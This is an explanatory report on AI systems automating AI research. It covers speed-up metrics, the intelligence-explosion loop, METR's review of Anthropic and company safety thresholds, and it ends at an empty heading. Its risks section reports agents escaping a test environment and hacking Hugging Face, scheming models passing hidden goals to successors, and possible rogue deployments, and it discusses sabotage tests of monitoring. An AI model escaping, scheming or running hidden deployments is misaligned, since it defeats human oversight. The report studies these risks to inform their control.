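# Managing the risks of automated AI research while speeding up defensive and commercial use

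## What automated AI research is and why it carries its own risks

Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, already do a good deal of it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate the whole process by 2028.

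Much automated AI research happens out of public view, because a company can use a new model in its own research before selling it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect a growing number of advanced systems to remain internal permanently. An internally deployed system may also have different permissions and safeguards from the version customers get.

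### The work, and how much of it AI does

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks involved in making a new model. They fall under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating results. The paper scores each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still drives and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Partial automation covers everything between 0 and full automation, which would mean a 5 on every task that progress depends on, including choosing what to try next.

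Coding is the most automated part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. We can learn little from these figures about who decided what code to write.

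*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure for the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. About three quarters of the work still needed closer human attention. The paper's 22 authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

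OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The company believes it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But an hour of agent time is worth less than an hour of a researcher's time. Of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once.

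Running experiments towards a fixed goal also suits current models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

The evidence is thinner on whether models can choose well what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This comparison favors the model because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the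 models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

Two tests of AI agents on whole research projects had opposite results. In one, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. In the other, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but they made no substantial progress on the questions and received two clear rejections. Two papers is a tiny sample, but the difference is probably due to scoring.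 Anthropic's staff had picked the problem and written the rubric, so the agents could always measure their progress.

Agents now do some project management, such as monitoring training runs and handing work to other agents. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few were turning up. High-level planning remains a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produce, and people still set the priorities. The gap also appears outside AI research. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on the organisation's own work tasks in November, and none met its standard for an employee. According to a summary by Globaia, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the same month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was assisting researchers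 rather than working autonomously.

### The feedback loop

Partial automation makes a company faster, but the larger worry is that the gains could compound. Better models do more and better research, which produces models that are better still or cheaper to run, and these add to the research workforce again. Earlier technologies also had such loops, as when better chips power better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI differs because it takes over a growing share of the work itself, and because a software improvement can be used almost immediately, whereas new hardware takes years to build. They call the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less, an intelligence explosion.

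AI could supply a far larger research workforce than the thousands of people frontier companies currently employ. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. If models had expert ability and cost no more to run than today's, the company could in principle run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

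Whether so many extra researchers would make progress accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour contributes, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate of A then varies with $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so it rises as the software improves only if λ is bigger than β. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research effort.

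If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can compensate, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a constant rate. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last. Computing has physical limits, so r cannot stay above 1 forever.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Using the average estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

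These estimates are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, and the estimates may attribute to better software some progress that came from more computing power. In that case, the true r would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. The estimates are a good reason to take acceleration seriously, but they are too uncertain to reliably predict when it would happen.

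### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are already inside r. Other frictions are not, and Chan and colleagues' calculation sets them aside.

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company that adds a million automated researchers but no chips may leave most of them waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, examines whether more thinking can replace some experiments. If it can, a fixed stock of chips need not hold research back, but it will if thinking and experiments only work in combination. The answer seems to depend on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, though nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle the question.

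Data may also run short. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around this by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. The same method suits AI research, because an agent can change some code and see at once whether training improves. It is mostly unsuited to biology, where the checks happen in a laboratory.

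Tasks that resist automation also limit how much AI research can speed up, because the slowest parts of a process set its pace. At Anthropic, Claude already produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic argues that human judgement won't necessarily remain the limit. It says most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so even models without good research taste would allow compounding gains. That seems plausible for the current approach to AI, but less so if the next advance needs a new approach.

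Finally, some steps take a long time, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. In the worked example above, the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, so developers would have to find most of their later gains without training a new model from scratch. They can improve one model repeatedly after its initial training, but how much they can gain this way is unknown.

### The risks

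Most dangers of advanced AI would exist without automated research, but automation changes how much time people have to deal with them and how many people are watching.

In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. IFP calls such fields "offence-dominant", meaning that defences cannot arrive in time to meet the new capability. Faster AI progress widens the gap because it speeds up design, which is most of the attacker's work, more than the logistics that take up most of the defender's. Computer security is more balanced, since attacks and defences can both be developed and distributed quickly as software, although organisations still have to install the fixes.

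Automation also weakens human oversight. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice a problem, and in time lose the expertise to recognise one. A model that hides goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call scheming, could pass those goals on if it is given the job of building its successor. Monitoring is already difficult. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the major companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation. The second finding is reassuring only while agents' capabilities stay roughly the same.

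The remaining danger is that power could concentrate in whoever holds the best unreleased models. Stix and colleagues point out that a company whose AI can do the work of researchers, its scarcest employees, has a reason to keep that AI to itself, and that the companies furthest ahead would be best placed to extend their lead. A government could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in the same way. IFP considers these risks speculative, and rivals have stayed close so far. Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models were four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. But if the leader were moving at ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the present rate.

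### The benefits

The case for automating AI research rests on the same acceleration. Chan and colleagues think it could bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years or decades. Anthropic suggests that more capable AI could help run more productive clinical trials, but acknowledges that no amount of intelligence can reveal a drug's effects over decades of use. The delays that make vaccines lag behind viruses would also hold back cures, so medicine would probably gain less than the pace of AI research alone suggests.

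AI is already helping defenders. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, so many that patching them became harder than finding them. OpenAI expects later systems to help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

Automated research could also make AI safer, because a system that can do AI research can work on alignment, the problem of getting models to follow human intentions. Fortune (2026) reports that some hope for a breakthrough on safety, while many safety experts fear that other capabilities would advance faster. The experiment on weak supervisors is encouraging, but its result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. OpenAI has a commercial incentive to be optimistic, yet it writes that it "cannot assume" alignment will keep pace.

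Many benefits do not require acceleration. Anthropic expects major changes to the economy even if models stopped improving now, because most businesses have barely begun to use them.

### One stock of models and chips

The risks of automated AI research are harder to manage because research, defence and commerce use the same models and chips. A model that finds vulnerabilities for a defender can also write code for the next training run, and chips used to serve customers can run automated researchers instead.

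In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving computing power to other models. The restriction changed which models they worked on but barely reduced the amount of research.

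IFP wants to steer such freed capacity towards customers, new applications and safety work. This is how it interprets "pacing", a term used in a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build the means to control the speed of automated AI development. Other controls have side effects. Barring a model from internal research may also take it away from the people studying its safety. Withholding a model from release keeps it from attackers, but also from customers and most defenders, while the company's own researchers continue to use it.

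## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic or OpenAI without AI, so researchers have to infer the speed-up from things they can count, such as test scores, lines of code and staff hours. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and recommend using them together, because none is reliable by itself. Some track how much of the research AI does, some how fast AI is improving, and others whether people can still check the work. One of these can easily change without the others. For example, a company could hand most of its coding to AI without making faster progress, or it could make faster progress because it bought more chips.

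### Test scores and task lengths

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, provide the cheapest evidence. In those closest to AI research, a model must fix software, train another model or replicate a published paper. These benchmarks cover coding far better than choosing what to study, and real projects have vaguer goals and less clear feedback. Test questions can also leak into training data. Good models soon score too close to the maximum for a test to measure further improvement, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's hacking evaluations. Companies also have a strong incentive to publish their good scores and leave out the bad ones.

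Researchers get round the exhaustion problem by combining many tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes one for mathematics, which assumes that a model of ability θ answers question j correctly with probability

$$P_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting this formula to many models' answers puts them all on one scale, even if the newest models get every old question right. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many benchmarks, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. But an index can't measure abilities that its tests miss. Its units are also arbitrary, so a model that gains points twice as fast isn't necessarily becoming useful twice as fast.

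Task length is easier to interpret. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. IFP uses a long-run estimate that this horizon doubles about every seven months, which is now out of date. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. But a researcher can't leave a model unsupervised on tasks it fails half the time, and the horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability. In March 2026, the best model's 80% horizon was only an hour and ten minutes.

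Benchmarks and time horizons mostly measure a model working alone, but researchers work with models. A controlled trial, in which some people use AI and others don't, would better measure how much AI speeds up their work. METR ran one with open-source developers in early 2025. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models were much weaker than today's, and many of the developers were new to them. There is now a large effect to measure, but METR can no longer easily repeat the trial because, as Kwa (2026) notes, developers have too strong a preference for using AI.

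### Lines of code

Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies about research. His model treats a researcher's output Y as a combination of code Q and everything else N, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

$$Y = Q^{\beta}N^{1-\beta}$$

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. It assumes that more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Kwa sets β, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, to one half. If code output rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

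The estimate barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work, and stays close to three. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding more than twenty times as productive. That would free up a great deal of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers now spend nearly all their time on it, and each hour is only about four times as productive.

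The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a figure from the middle of that range cuts Kwa's estimate to about two. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Overall, his central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive by the spring of 2026, though others at METR disagree.

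### What staff report

Asking researchers how much AI helps them takes little effort and covers work that doesn't show up in the code, but it also produces some very strange numbers.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was poorly framed, had too few respondents and offered answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

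A month later, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what that could mean. An employee might mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, though perhaps nobody would have done half of those tasks without it. Or the employee might mean that having AI is as valuable as having a company four times the size. The most demanding meaning, which Redwood calls "serial labour acceleration", is that AI is as valuable as working four times faster on everything, including meetings. That is worth much more than extra staff, since four people rarely finish a project in a quarter of the time one person would take. Redwood guessed at the time that the serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees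 would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Better questions would make surveys more informative. In its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, which at least keeps fast but pointless work from counting as a research gain. METR still considers surveys "flawed but useful", and the main flaw is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. Asking the same employees the same question every few months might reveal a trend, even if the size of the speedup they report is unreliable.

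### Budgets, chips and oversight

Company records don't rely on researchers' self-assessments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest using software to log how researchers spend their time, counting research staff by seniority, and breaking down how a company uses its computing power. If AI is replacing researchers, the company should be using more chips to run models internally and spending a growing share of its research budget on computing. But opening a large data centre would cause the same rise in spending without any automation, so the computing figures mean little without other measures.

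These measurements would also help settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Chan and colleagues point out that better estimates of r, the returns to research effort, require data on how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Outsiders currently have to guess how companies divide it.

Other proposed metrics concern oversight. A company can track how often AI-written code or analysis turns out to have defects, and compare work that people reviewed closely with work they approved after little review. It can keep a list of what AI systems may do without approval, and survey staff on how far AI shapes major decisions, such as whether to start a training run. It can also tell a model to sabotage experiments in a sealed test environment and count how many attempts the monitoring catches. This wouldn't show whether the model would try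 sabotage unprompted, so the company also needs to count real attempts. If defects and AI's role in major decisions were both increasing, that would be a concern even if the company's research weren't speeding up.

Comparing teams matters too. If AI doubles the output of the people improving capabilities but does little for the people working on safety, a company-wide average won't show this imbalance.

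### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let an outside team from METR examine much of this data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and that Anthropic invited the review while preparing to sell shares to the public.

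METR's main measurement uses the AECI. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, the interval covers only statistical noise. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. The scores for Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would make later growth look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the comparison could understate its real gains. These explanations have opposite implications for Anthropic's progress, and there isn't enough public evidence to determine which is right.

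Based on the index and other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up could be smaller on messier work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

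Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR could share its broad conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the full evidence seems far from decisive, since METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. The 80% figure is therefore best treated as the informed opinion of a few people who saw more than anyone else outside the company. The 1.9 figure is firmer, because METR could at least publish how it varies with the method.

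Anthropic's earlier public statements show why an outside check is useful. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's own leading indicators. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy takes effect at two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

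### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling overall progress would take far more than doubling what researchers get done, so it is a larger effect than it may sound next to staff reports of fourfold productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

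AI improves through better software and through larger training runs. Researchers only produce the software. If a share s of normal progress comes from software, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, then software progress must speed up by a factor k such that

$$sk + (1-s) = 2$$

k is 2.5 if software normally contributes two thirds of progress, and 3 if it contributes half. This matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

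Software progress in turn depends on both labour and computing for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally. In a Cobb-Douglas function like Kwa's, that means

$$k = L^{1/2}C^{1/2}$$

where L is the speed-up in labour and C is any extra growth in experimental computing. If C is 1, because the supply of chips is growing no faster than before, then L has to be the square of k. Squaring 2 and 3 gives a labour speed-up of between four and nine.

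Cotra then raises her estimate a little, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at double speed, researchers need still more help just to keep up that pace. Her final guess is a gain of about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic probably couldn't have matched that by hiring any number of people. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar gain, twelvefold, but this is only weak support for her guess because people judge their own productivity so badly.

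The calculation is useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. Redwood gives labour a slightly larger weight, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and concludes that doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3. It also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would change the required speed-up to about 4 and about 21 respectively. Anthropic suggested in the spring that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, or about a fortyfold gain if its staff survey is taken literally. Redwood found this estimate very hard to believe.

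The starting figure matters just as much. Starting from METR's lower estimate of 1.4 and keeping Cotra's equal weights, with software contributing two thirds of progress, gives a labour speed-up of about 2.6. Kwa inferred almost exactly the same figure from Anthropic's code. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the two figures cover different months and Kwa left out any help with tasks other than coding. But it does mean that the public evidence is consistent with a speed-up much smaller than tenfold.

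Finally, the model assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce chips, at least partly. If it can't, the doubling METR measured would need another explanation.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly extrapolates to fully self-improving AI, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. One year of faster growth at one company is weak evidence for such extrapolations, especially when the growth rate of the index used to measure it may have risen by as little as a tenth.

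### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment. AI also writes most of the code at Anthropic, so the share of code written by AI is evidently a poor measure of the pace of progress.

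In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. His claim and the October finding could both be true. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, help from AI may be what keeps progress steady. Still, a remark about faster Gemini releases is weaker evidence than an index the company has tracked over time.

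Epoch AI has the advantage of working outside the companies. In April 2026 it examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress on three, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, had accelerated relative to a straight-line trend from 2023. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024 and improved two to three times as fast as other models. So a new training method can accelerate progress without AI doing the research. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

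Reasoning models alone can't easily explain METR's finding, because its comparison period runs to October 2025 and already includes many of them. But IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no *recent* speed-up. The results may differ because METR saw data on unreleased models and picked up a change before it reached the public. Alternatively, Anthropic may have sped up while the industry as a whole did not, or its models may do unusually well on its own version of the index. If the acceleration is real and continues, Epoch AI's public figures should show it before long, which makes them a good test of METR's conclusion.

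### Disclosure and rivals

IFP lists five categories of information that would help outsiders understand automated research:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much each training method contributes to progress
- capabilities specific to AI research, including generating ideas and managing projects
- each company's own automation, including its staffing, its use of chips and the gap between its internal and public models
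- risk management practices and incidents
- the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave

US law requires companies to publish very little in the first three categories, which are the ones that reveal the speed-up.

Anthropic says its redactions protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This reason has merit, because a faster rival would add to the risk that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also keep evidence from elected representatives. When a committee of the UK Parliament asked for the full assessment, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, while accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

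IFP thinks the commercial and geopolitical worries are manageable. It argues that most frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the general science, and that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It would make an exception for specific breakthroughs. It also notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

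That argument is strongest for rates and totals. A rival that learns Anthropic is moving twice as fast does not learn how to do the same, though it may decide that trying is worth the money. Evidence about *why* progress sped up is needed to show whether AI was the cause, but it is also more likely to reveal a method. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

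Proposals differ on whether companies should have to report these measurements. IFP wants companies to publish them voluntarily and would reserve legal requirements for risk management, incidents and the documents on model behaviour. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Voluntary publication is simpler, but it lets a company stop when the results become embarrassing. Mandatory confidential reports would prevent that without revealing the details to rivals, provided the recipients can keep them secret.

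*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments could collect such figures confidentially and perhaps combine them into industry-wide totals. Combining them would work fairly well for computing's share of research spending, for example, but badly for the speed-up itself. METR estimates a doubling at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind reports no significant change, so an industry average would hide the company that most needs monitoring.

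## Risk thresholds in company safety policies and what they trigger

Measuring the speed of AI research does little good unless someone acts on the result. In their safety frameworks, frontier companies commit to responses, mostly in if-then form. The company names a capability or research speed in advance and promises certain safeguards if tests show that its models have reached it. This lets the company release weaker models without paying for protections they don't need, and make the hard decision before it has a finished model that it badly wants to sell.

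Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a fairly simple threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets it if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon, with potentially catastrophic results. The safeguards this triggers include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Testers can check a single model for this ability, and the filters address the danger directly.

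Thresholds that trigger safeguards suit automated AI R&D less well than other risks. Much of the danger comes from the pace of a whole company's research, which no test of a single model can measure. There is also no obvious safeguard to trigger, because a filter that stopped staff from using AI for research would end the activity the company wants to speed up.

Since its first policy in September 2023, Anthropic has loosened its rules both for judging whether a model has reached a risk threshold and for what must happen if it has. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which might miss new risks, and instead required a general case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It has since dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, and now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. Both changes make sense because tests and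 defences quickly go out of date, but they leave more to the judgement of the company's leaders.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's current wording took effect on July 8, 2026, and a company can meet it in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other, which matters more for now, is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, three things must be true:

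- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
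- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If a company normally triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain, then at double the rate it would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic added the last condition's emphasis on further acceleration in July to settle a case that had come up in discussion. In that case, AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is only steady because good ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since a steady trend may stay steady. Google DeepMind could be in roughly this position, with an index that rises at a constant rate and a chief who credits AI for recent gains. The exclusion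 is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress. However, people who hand over most of their research to AI also lose the ability to check it, whether or not progress accelerates.

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve.

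Anthropic keeps its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer past the threshold be able to argue strongly that:

- even the most capable states could not steal its models or use them to cause a catastrophe
- its own employees, including the chief executive, could not do so either
- the models have not acquired dangerous goals

The protection against theft would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. That level is meant to withstand most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

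Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's protections are worse. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation in a tight race. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

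### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI now believes it has an automated research intern, which sounds fairly close to this threshold, although it still needs a good deal of help. A model reaches "Critical" when it can do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI would recognise this from an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or from several months of progress at a pace that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

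At the High threshold, OpenAI must meet a stricter security standard. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a much stronger response than Anthropic's, but it comes much later. A company making progress twice as fast would meet the main part of Anthropic's condition, but would have to become about two and a half times faster still to reach OpenAI's fivefold mark.

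OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. The board can reverse it. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger.

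The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The acceleration level applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft at each level, and its own governance bodies must review a safety case before a public launch or a large internal deployment. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", so outsiders can't tell how far the steady progress that DeepMind reported in October is from the acceleration level. DeepMind also treats its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other companies do.

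OpenAI's competitor clause is the narrowest of these on paper, because OpenAI can invoke the clause only after a rival has released something dangerous. Still, each company can use the others' conduct to justify its own. If Anthropic won't meet the full standard while a rival falls short of it, and DeepMind's adoption depends on what other developers do, each could wait for the others indefinitely without breaking its own policy.

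### How Anthropic's verdict changed

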